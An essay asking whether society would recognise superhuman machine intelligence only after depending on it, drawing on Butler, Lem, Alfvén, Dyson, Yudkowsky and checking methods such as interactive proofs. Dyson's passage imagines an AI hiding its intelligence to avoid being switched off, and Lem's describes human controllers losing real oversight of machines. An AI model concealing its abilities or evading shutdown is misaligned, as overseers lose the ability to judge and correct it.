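# Whether society would recognise superhuman machine intelligence only after coming to depend on it

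## What it would mean to recognise a superhuman machine

Superhuman machine intelligence is the ability of a computer system to do intellectual work better than the best humans. A machine can be superhuman at one task, such as chess, or generally superhuman, meaning better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Machines of the narrow kind have existed for years. Whether people would notice the general kind is a separate question from when it will arrive and whether people could control it. According to the late-recognition view, machines will improve in small steps and people will rely on them a little more each year, so by the time it is common knowledge that the machines are superhuman, society will be unable to do without them.

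### From one task to nearly all tasks

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, contains the definition that later writers quote most. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He seems to have assumed that people would recognise such a machine. He expected it to be very expensive and wrote that such machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved", reactions that suggest people would have noticed their abilities.

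The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a slightly looser standard than Good, who required superiority in all intellectual activities. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His later definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a sample of definitions, requires an intellect to outperform humans by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". Under either definition, a machine could qualify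 and still do worse than people at something, and anyone who doubted its superiority could keep citing that weakness.

Neither definition specifies a sign that a machine has met it. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote that a superintelligent AI might arrive without warning. He contrasted this with the sonic boom that people in California heard when the X-1 aircraft broke the sound barrier in 1947.

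It also matters which humans the machine is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets the bar for superintelligence well above any individual: the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The report fixes the year because people do better work with better tools. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it. The same machine could therefore pass Bostrom's test years before it passed this one.

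*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Performance ranges from "emerging" to "superhuman", which the paper defines as outperforming 100% of humans. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are classed as superhuman at narrow tasks. When the paper was last revised, in September 2025, it listed no system as superhuman across a wide range of tasks. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the given level on most tasks. Morris and colleagues declined to set the percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100, so there is no agreed cut-off for calling a system "generally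 superhuman".

In practice the two axes do not move together. AI systems are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes pockets of high competence and holes of high error, and adds that the errors are local and opaque, so a user has trouble inferring where the holes are. Its most direct evidence is a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The unevenness also complicates comparisons between machines. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index of the research group Epoch AI but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

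Some of the unevenness is between checkable and open-ended tasks, and this difference matters a good deal for recognition. A checkable task is one whose answer can be tested by someone who could not have found it. A chess game has a winner, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. An open-ended task, such as writing a strategy, a policy or a research plan, has no such test, so someone has to judge the result, and the judge may be less able than whoever did the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI systems achieve on the two kinds of task. Standard tests mostly cover checkable tasks, because benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Existing tests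 also lack robust comparisons with human performance, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Public evidence is therefore most complete for the tasks machines do best, and even for those it often leaves out how well the best people would have done.

### Knowing, understanding and acting

Knowing that a machine is better, understanding how it is better, and acting on that knowledge can each occur without the others, though people often confuse the three.

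A weak chess player can know from match results that Stockfish would beat any human and still have no idea why one of its moves is good. The player lacks comprehension, which means understanding how or why an answer is right rather than only knowing that it is. The distinction is even clearer with formal proofs, because once a checking program has accepted a proof, a reader can be sure of the theorem without having followed any of the argument.

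People can also fail to act on what they know, in which case better information would not help much. Good came to expect this failure. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat quotes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

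People also sometimes act as though a machine is good without having checked. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted it although it missed two thirds of cases.

Recognition here means that belief in a machine's superiority is common enough among decision-makers to change what they do. A society could recognise a machine's superiority in medicine even if none of its doctors understood the machine's reasoning. A belief that everyone held but nobody acted on would not count as recognition.

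Recognition also depends on who is judging. A single expert can reach a judgement in an afternoon. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a well-known writer on the use of AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", after asking it to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things. That is a judgement about human-level ability, so it falls short of recognising a generally superhuman machine. An institution needs a way to compare the machine with its own staff, and someone with the authority to act on the result. Epoch AI makes this comparison by giving models tasks that its employees regularly do and holding the results to the standard it expects of human work.

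Recognition by a society is harder to define, because decisions are spread across legislatures, regulators, courts, professional bodies and large employers. Convincing a few hundred officials and executives might be enough in a field they control, even if most of the public disagreed. If officials remained unconvinced, public belief would not change their decisions.

### Three dates

For any field of work, say tax law or the reading of X-rays, three dates can be set out:

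- S, when machines surpass the best humans in the field.
- D, when machines become indispensable, so built into work and institutions that removing them would cost more than society is willing to bear.
- R, when recognition is common enough, among those who decide, to change what they do.

S depends on ability alone. Morris and colleagues make this a principle of their grid: a system counts if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since law, ethics or a clumsy interface may hold back a capable machine. S can therefore pass while the machine is still in a laboratory. D depends on use and R on belief, and neither requires that the machine actually be better. For that reason the dates can fall in any order, and some of them may never come. (In chess, S and R have both passed. It is hard to see D ever following, since no institution would collapse without chess programs.)

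| Order | What happens | Does D come before R? |
|---|---|---|
| S, D, R | Machines surpass people, become indispensable, and only then win recognition | Yes |
| D, S, R | People depend on a machine that is still worse than the best humans; it overtakes them unnoticed | Yes |
| S, R, D | People recognise the machine's superiority first and come to depend on it afterwards | No |
| R, S, D | Belief runs ahead of the facts; the machine catches up with its reputation before anyone depends on it | No |
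| R, D, S | People come to depend on a machine because they wrongly think it superior; it later becomes so | No |
| D, R, S | People depend on a machine and then overrate it, before it surpasses them | Yes, but the belief is premature |
| D, and never S | People depend on a machine that is never superior at all | No superiority to recognise |

On the late-recognition view, D comes before R and the superiority recognised is real, so the view predicts one of the top two rows. Decision-makers who recognise the machine's superiority after D can still change liability rules, training or oversight, but their recognition comes too late to inform the decision whether to depend on it. Slow adoption would allow more time for recognition before dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields use lags decades behind invention, and a lag that long between S and D would leave plenty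 of time for R.

D depends partly on what people believe, because the loss a society is willing to bear can change. If recognition came with enough alarm, people might accept a loss they had earlier thought unbearable, and the machine would no longer be indispensable. S also arrives at different times in different fields, and machines become generally superhuman only once they have surpassed people in nearly all of them. By then society may have depended on them for years in the fields where they surpassed people first. A claim that dependence will come before recognition should therefore specify whether it concerns one field or nearly all fields.

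The following case is invented. A country controls its rivers with forty reservoirs, and engineers decide each day how much water to release. In year 1 the water authority installs a machine that proposes releases, and the engineers overrule it about one day in five. By year 3 its plans are better than those of the best engineer (S). One engineer suspects this from her own notes, but serious floods are rare, the overruling makes the machine's performance hard to judge from the record, and the authority has never investigated. Engineers retire without successors, and the authority approves new housing on the assumption that the reservoirs can run closer to their limits than any human team could manage. By year 6 a return to manual control would mean evacuating two towns (D). In year 9 an inquiry into a flood replays the whole record and finds that the rejected plans would nearly always have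 done better, and the ministry forbids the engineers to overrule the machine (R).

The order is S, D, R. The inquiry established that the machine's plans were better, but none of its members could explain why the machine had half emptied a lake in a dry spring. The ministry therefore recognised that the machine was better without understanding how. If the same replay had been run in year 4, R would have come before D, while the authority could still have kept a trained team. If the machine had never become better than the best engineer, D would still have happened in year 6, because neither the retirements nor the building permits depended on its being better.

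### Where AI stands in December 2026

As of December 2026, no AI system is generally superhuman, but the strongest ones beat the best humans at a growing number of tasks, most of which have results that can be checked. Genewein and colleagues call current models "already superhuman in many respects". They list proofs of open mathematical problems, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Models do less well on open-ended work. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the successors of both, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects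 of its employees. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

### Four positions

There are four competing views of how these dates will fall. The late-recognition view is that machines improve in steps too small to make society ask whether they are superhuman, and that society acknowledges that they are only when it can no longer give them up. A second view is that superiority shows in results, so R follows soon after S whether or not anyone understands the machines. A third is that a lesser mind cannot establish the general superiority of a greater one even in principle, so people may come to believe that S has passed but can never know it. The fourth is that there is no single threshold to recognise, because intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could overtake humanity.

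## The case that recognition comes gradually and too late

The late-recognition view is older than the computer. Its best-known advocates were novelists, essayists and a physicist who wrote under a false name, and they mostly told stories instead of listing premises. Written out as an argument, the view goes roughly like this:

1. Machines improve in steps so small that no single step makes decision-makers ask whether machines now surpass people.
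2. People get used to each step. They stop finding the new ability remarkable, and often stop counting it as intelligence.
3. No public event tells everyone at once that machines have become superhuman, so people who suspect it have little reason to expect others to act with them.
4. Each step makes it worthwhile to hand over a little more work, and people lose the skills and arrangements they would need to take the work back.
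5. Machines become indispensable in this way before anything overcomes the habits and the silence that hold recognition back.
6. Something does overcome them eventually.

Therefore society will recognise superhuman machines, but only after it can no longer do without them.

The claims about small steps, habit and the missing signal show at most that recognition will be slow. It will come too late only if dependence on the machines grows faster than belief in their superhuman intelligence, and none of the classic writers who held this view measured how fast either grows.

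### Small steps

Samuel Butler, an English writer and then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press in June 1863. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, since people keep and improve the machines that serve them. People were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which Butler expected to become for machines what intellect had been for humanity. He predicted that machines would become the superior race "in the course of ages", but would treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed and repair them.

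The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. If people cannot do this, Butler wrote, "the mischief is already done". He was in effect proposing to test whether society had reached D, the date at which machines become indispensable, by asking whether it could still get rid of them. The test does not measure how capable the machines are. Britain might well have failed it in 1863, because its cities could hardly have fed themselves without steam engines, which have no intellect.

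Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel that grew out of the letter, contains the psychological half of the argument. The narrator translates a treatise by a scholar from an imaginary country. The scholar predicts that custom is so strong, and each step so slight, that people will never feel the change and "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Yet the treatise persuades his countrymen, who destroy all the machinery of the previous 271 years. Recognition comes in time in the novel because one man compared the machines of his day with those of several centuries earlier instead of those of the year before.

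Small improvements can add up to a large one without being noticed if each version of a system is compared only with the version before it. Suppose a hospital reviews its reliance on a diagnostic program only when a new version is at least 20% better than the last, and each quarterly version is 5% better. No version ever prompts a review, yet after five years the program is about 2.65 times as good as at the start (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). If the hospital had compared every version with the first, it would have held a review within a year, because four such gains come to about 22%.

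People do seem to raise the standard for machine intelligence as machines improve. In a 2015 essay for Edge, a website on science and ideas, the physician Beatrice Golomb gave the example of telling men's faces from women's. People evolved to do this well, but computers had surpassed them at it 25 years earlier. That defeat never became a public landmark as the defeat at chess did. Golomb expected the same of machine supremacy as a whole, which "may go unnoticed" while people take each advance for granted.

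*Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a thought experiment from *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist's book of speculation about future technology. Lem imagined a giant gramophone that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers and understands none of them. It cannot follow a conversation that refers back to earlier questions, so its designer improves it. After many redesigns it can reason and can recognise the same idea in different words, and by then it is an intelligent machine. Lem asked when consciousness had arisen in it and could find no such moment. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could put an exact date on S, when machines surpass people. It is a weaker reason to expect people to miss the change altogether, because anyone who talked to the first gramophone and then to the last machine would notice the difference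 at once.

### Controllers who control nothing

Elsewhere in *Summa Technologiae*, which Joanna Zylinska translated into English in 2014, Lem described how people could keep every formal power over their machines and still lose control. In his example, machines each manage production, trade and research in one region. They come into conflict over investment and energy, so a higher authority has to settle their disputes, and people insist on being that authority. But the disputes involve far more variables than a person can keep in mind, so the human controllers turn to machines of their own to help them decide.

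Lem then argued that the coordinators are worth building only if they can handle more variables than a person can, in which case no person can assess their results independently. The human "controller" is then "not really controlling anything; he only thinks he is". He carries the information tape from one machine to another, and when two machines disagree, he has no grounds for choosing between them and might as well toss a coin. Adding a third machine to check the other two doesn't solve the problem, because he can't independently assess its results either.

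Lem considered one remedy, a law against building any coordinator whose work its human controllers cannot assess. He dismissed it as "pure fiction", because a growing economy would need more regulation than people could supply and would exceed the limit. In his gentlest version, the machines seize nothing and only give advice, which people are free to reject. Each time people reject it, they find that the machines' plan would have served them better, and after "several painful lessons" they stop doing so.

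Lem drew on cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from that field, explains much of the dilemma's force. Under this law, a controller needs about as much variety as whatever it controls. Suppose a system can suffer 1,000 different disturbances, each of which calls for its own response, and its controller has only 100 responses. However well the controller chooses, at least ten different outcomes remain possible when the goal is one. *Engineers' Dreams* (Dyson, 2008), a short story by the historian of computing George Dyson, extends the law. Its subject, a retired engineer at Google, reflects that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

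Lem's dilemma has gaps, however. People may be able to check some of the coordinators' work, just as a clerk who could never have written a national railway timetable can still verify that no two trains occupy the same track at the same time. Disagreement between machines is also more useful than Lem allowed. He explained that two coordinators may differ because they weigh competing needs differently, such as supply in one region and demand in another. People can decide how much each need should count without doing the mathematics, provided someone can extract the weights from the machines.

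A more serious problem with using Lem to support the late-recognition view is that his people know the machines are better. They build coordinators because coordinators can manage what people cannot, and every painful lesson confirms this. People recognise the machines' superiority at this task before they come to depend on them, and they lose control anyway. Lem's argument therefore supports a bleaker conclusion, that early recognition might not help.

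A defender could reply that recognition happens one field at a time. A ministry knows that a machine balances the electricity supply better than its engineers, a bank knows the same about credit, and nobody is responsible for putting these cases together. Society could then recognise machines' superiority in time in every field and still fail to notice that they had become generally superhuman. This seems the best version of the view to take from Lem, although he did not put it that way.

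### Collapse and contentment

In Hannes Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), a power cut shows people how far their dependence on machines has gone. Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, published the book under the name Olof Johannesson, and Naomi Walford translated it into English in 1968. The narrator is a historian of the far future. Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, an essay about the book and a lost opera based on it, takes this historian to be a computer, while SF Encyclopedia's entry *Johannesson, Olof* leaves open that it may be human.

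In Alfvén's history, people look after computers more devotedly as the machines become more valuable. They follow the computers' advice in more and more fields, until the narrator ventures to call the advice "commands". Alfvén called their reason for doing so the Sociological Complexity Theorem. Before computers, calculating a three-day weather forecast took more than three days, so the forecast came too late. Governments had the same problem, because by the time leaders had studied a society, agreed on measures and carried them out, new inventions had changed the society and the measures no longer fitted. More leaders would not have helped, because speech and writing are slow ways to exchange ideas, and large organisations work worse than small ones.

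The theorem is fictional, and no one has proved anything like it, but it rests on a reasonable condition, that people cannot steer something that changes faster than they can study it and respond. Under this condition, dependence can also reinforce itself. A government that uses computers to keep up with change will find it harder to do without them if the same computers speed up invention elsewhere.

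Then the power fails everywhere at once. According to Triple Canopy's summary of the plot, nobody knows how to supply food and water without computers, and most people die. The survivors reconstruct their culture from archives and museums. They now recognise their dependence on computers, but they blame the disaster on human error and deepen that dependence, because they think it safest to keep people away from society's most important functions.

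Dyson imagined a far happier version. In *Turing's Cathedral*, an essay he wrote in 2005 after a visit to Google, he asked what sign of a true AI people should expect. He suspected that the real sign would be "a circle of cheerful, contented, intellectually and physically well-nourished people" around the machine, though unexplained wealth might also be a sign, as might a demand for data, storage and an uninterrupted power supply. He did not expect the machine to announce itself, because that might provoke someone to pull the plug. *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019) later defined an intelligent machine as one clever enough to hide its intelligence. The 2005 essay closes with a line by the novelist Simon Ings, in which machines overtake humanity so smoothly and usefully that only a fool or a prophet would have complained.

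Dyson admitted that he could not test the idea. Contented people are evidence of a hidden AI only to the extent that they are more likely to be found with one than without it, and a profitable company with a good canteen could also keep people content. His other signs have been no more useful. *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, covers how the company would pay for more than $1 trillion of infrastructure. That is an enormous demand for processing and power, and the people behind it discuss it openly as a business plan. Dyson's idea still explains why nobody would complain. People look for a fault when a machine harms them, but a machine that makes them comfortable gives them no reason to ask how capable it has become.

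*If What We Say Is What We Mean*, de Saint Phalle's 1968 article in the Harvard Crimson, counted 45,000 computers in the United States and warned that they had become indispensable in almost every field of knowledge. It also quotes the chief programmer of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab as saying that his group was still working on things that children solve by the age of two. A century earlier, Butler had declared that human servitude to machines was already under way. If both writers were right about dependence, society can come to depend on machines long before they surpass people, which gives some support to the view that recognition comes too late. If they were wrong, their false alarms give later officials a reason to ignore a true one.

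### Definitions that move

Habit can also change what people mean by intelligence. *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that a century ago, most people would have counted fast calculation and a large memory as part of intelligence. Once computers had both, people kept the word for what machines still could not do, such as logical reasoning and conversation. In *The Mind of the Machine*, written in the 1960s when computers still played chess badly, Arthur C. Clarke was sure that a computer would one day be world champion and that die-hards would then say chess "doesn't involve real thinking".

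In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the word "justaism" for a similar move, dismissing an AI system as "just a" predictor of words or "just a" pile of arithmetic. He replies that a person could be described as just a bundle of neurons, so the description alone settles nothing.

If people always raise the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it, no achievement can convince them. But raising the standard is sometimes reasonable. People once took chess as a sign of general intelligence because every strong chess player they had met could also hold a conversation and cook a meal. A program that won at chess and could do nothing else showed that the game did not require those other abilities, and anyone who had thought it did was right to change their mind. One can tell such learning from evasion by checking when the objection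 was first made. In 1964 Lem described a machine that could answer any question but understood nothing, so a person who now doubts that good conversation proves understanding need not be making an excuse after the fact.

Shifting definitions delay recognition mainly where a decision depends on the term itself, as it would under a law or contract that takes effect when "artificial general intelligence" arrives. Aaronson separates the factual question of whether AI will surpass people at every task from the philosophical question of whether it really thinks. Recognition, in the sense of a belief that changes decisions, concerns the factual question. A grandmaster who insists that a chess program does not think may still refuse to bet against it.

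### The missing alarm

Even people who have noticed a change may wait for others to act first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, based an argument on this in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starting from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three ordinary students sat together, someone reported it in three of the eight groups (38%).

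The last figure is strikingly low. If each of three students had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance that all three would sit still would have been 0.25³, or under 2%, so about 98% of groups would have reported the smoke. The students held each other back because each tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so each saw two calm people.

Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Smoke under a door may be better evidence of a fire, but it does not create this common knowledge. He argued that nothing would do so for AGI. Experts would keep saying it was decades away until very near the end, partly because even the people building a technology misjudge how close it is. In 1901, two years before his first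 powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that human flight was fifty years away.

Yudkowsky was writing about preparing for a machine that did not yet exist, but his argument also applies to one that does. An official who privately believes that a system outperforms her whole department would have to be the first to say so, among colleagues who seem untroubled.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied in 2021 with *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She accepted that fear of embarrassment can hold a group back, but found the choice between an alarm and no alarm too stark. Accumulating evidence, conversation and a respected person speaking up can each make it a little easier for the next person to act. Later events favour her on this point. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction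 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It became much easier to raise the subject in public, although no single event had served as an alarm. The statement was about future danger, though, and did not claim that any machine was already superhuman.

The comparison with the smoke-filled room also fails to account for incentives. A student who reported smoke risked embarrassment and stood to gain nothing, whereas AI companies gain customers and investors when people believe their machines are superhuman, so they have a strong incentive to say so early. Society may hear these claims constantly and have trouble deciding when to believe them.

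### If the change were sudden

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that once machines could improve themselves, change would probably come faster than in any earlier technical revolution, rather than in small steps. He took the idea of runaway self-improvement from Good and used "singularity" for the point at which it makes old ways of predicting the future useless. He thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been "catatonic".

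If Vinge was right, people would have no time to get used to each step, and a shock that large might produce recognition within days. That could still be too late. Society might already depend on weaker machines when the runaway began, and if those same machines abruptly improved, dependence would come first, then superhuman intelligence, then recognition. The runaway might also happen inside a laboratory, where only a few people would see it. Vinge's scenario therefore weakens the claims about small steps and habit much more than the conclusion that recognition would come too late. In the line by Ings that Dyson quoted, the machines overtake humanity "so fast and so smoothly", which suggests that a painless change could pass without complaint at any speed.

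Vinge also expected earlier symptoms, such as the automation of more and more skilled jobs. Decision-makers who watched for them would have some warning before a sudden change, but they would still have to agree on what the symptoms meant.

### The Turing test and "whooshing by"

The Turing test, the most famous milestone in AI, offers a partial check on this argument. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

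Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the test in this form for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then picked the one they believed to be human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of cases when the researchers told it to play a shy young person steeped in internet culture, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56% with the same instruction. Without it, they picked the two models in only 36% and 38% of cases respectively, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23%. Judges facing GPT-4.5 with the instruction therefore identified the real person only 27% of the time, well below Turing's 70%.

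The result made news but changed little. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that it hardly mattered. Jones and Bergen themselves described the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is and only indirectly of its intelligence. Some people had considered the milestone passed even before the experiment. Windows Central reported that in 2024 Sam Altman used the Turing test as his example of an achievement that people had thought impossible five years earlier but that left society much the same once it was reached.

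People who expect recognition to come late can cite the muted reaction when a machine passed the Turing test, a goal that had stood for 75 years, as an early example. Another explanation is that people noticed the result but had no decision to change. No government or employer had planned to do anything when a machine passed, because seeming human for five minutes has little bearing on who should diagnose patients or write tax law. Telling the two explanations apart would require a milestone that decision-makers had committed in advance to act on.

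Altman's statements about AGI trace a blurred threshold, because in under a year he came to describe it as already built without naming a day on which it arrived. In January 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling the term "not useful". In Kantrowitz's interview of 18 December he proposed that everyone agree AGI had already happened. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying, "AGI kinda went whooshing by. It didn't change the world that much". He said it might change the world in the long term, and described a "fuzzy period" in which more and more people think that AGI exists. By July 2026, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, he thought the singularity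 had arrived too.

Altman's claim that AGI arrived without changing the world much fits the idea that thresholds pass without a signal, but it fits poorly with the rest of the late-recognition view. If he was right, society did not yet depend on AGI when he announced its arrival and could still have given it up. He also had an obvious commercial interest in the announcement.

In the same interview, Altman changed the standard, suggesting that a system should count as superintelligent when it can outperform any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. These jobs are open-ended. Simulations might give some indication, but the only convincing way to find out whether a machine governs better than any president is to let it govern. Anyone who waits for that evidence accepts that society will depend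 on the machine before recognising it as superintelligent.

Among people in the industry, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, has come closest to saying that late recognition is already happening. In an August 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he discussed his belief that society may have entered an era of AGI without fully recognising it. He argued that most people have quietly adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier, and that the biggest changes may come gradually. This is Butler's point about custom, and the adaptation is easy to observe. It is less clear whether it amounts to a failure to recognise superior machines. The models in Hong's tests still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff, so some of the people who have not updated their view of AI may simply be judging it by the work they need done.

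## The case that superiority shows in results

People can judge a machine by the work it does for them without understanding it. Someone who could never run 100 metres in ten seconds can read a stopwatch, and a patient who knows no surgery can compare the survival rates of two surgeons' patients. If machines come to do better work than the best humans, people will be able to see the work, so R, the date of recognition, should follow soon after S, the date when machines surpass people. Society would then still be free to decide how far to depend on them.

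This view assumes that superior ability leads to better results, and that people can tell better results from worse ones even when they could have produced neither. The first assumption is nearly true by definition. The second holds only for some tasks, and computer scientists have worked out in some detail why it can hold at all.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The obvious method is to divide by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, works. A quicker solver might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Whoever receives the answer can confirm it by multiplying 83 by 97, without the patience for the first method or the insight for the second.

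The gap in effort between finding a number's factors and checking them widens as the number grows. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using computing that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. An ordinary laptop can multiply the two factors back together in far less than a second.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.) Whether a delivery van can visit 40 towns in under 1,000 kilometres is such a problem, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. If no such route exists, there may be no short proof of that. People can therefore often confirm that a machine's plan beats their own, which is all they need to recognise superiority, even if they cannot confirm that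 the plan is the best possible.

Most computer scientists believe that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one, but by the autumn of 2026 nobody had proved it. This is known as the P versus NP question. In September a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) disputed a prediction made there that no answer would come soon, suggesting that the proof might be a very long string of characters, checkable in Lean, with nothing extremely surprising in it.

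### How a weak questioner can test a strong prover

Even when a claim has no short proof, a questioner may be able to test it by cross-examining whoever makes it. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a questioner with little computing power asks unpredictable questions of a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying.

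In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, but his friend says one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. She will be right every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man is sure that his friend can see a difference he cannot see.

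Building on work by Carsten Lund and others, Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that a questioner can use this method to check, with a negligible chance of error, any claim that a computer with a modest memory could settle given practically unlimited time. One such claim is that the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, however large the board. The questioner cannot follow all the lines of play, so they translate the claim into one about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1, and the prover has to supply one of them.

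Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover supplies a false polynomial and the questioner tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance of missing the lie is at most 10 in a million. Otherwise the prover has to defend a new false claim about a simpler polynomial. After enough rounds, the claim is simple enough for the questioner to check unaided.

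Shamir's theorem shows that a weaker mind can check some of a stronger mind's claims. It applies only to claims exact enough to turn into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that with a claim like "this treaty will keep the peace".

### Measuring strength from wins and losses

In games, people can also measure how much better one player is than another. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. Each player has a number, and if players A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A is

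E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, so E = 1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.91. The stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. After each game a player's rating moves by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With a factor of 10, this favourite gains only 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat, so an inflated rating soon falls.

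The same calculation extends to players too strong for any human to test at the board. If one program is rated 400 points above the best human and a second is rated 400 points above the first, the formula gives the second program an expected score of 99% against the human. Spectators could establish this by watching the two programs play each other.

### Chess, Go and the Master account

The earliest famous case gave only weak evidence of machine superiority. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by 3½ to 2½, and a one-point margin over six games is common between equal players. IBM declined Kasparov's request for a rematch. The argument over whether machines were better lasted until about 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Three years later, a program on a mobile phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

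Go players faced the same doubt after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1. A player only as strong as Lee would win at least four games in about 19% of five-game matches against him. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, said AlphaGo could not beat him.

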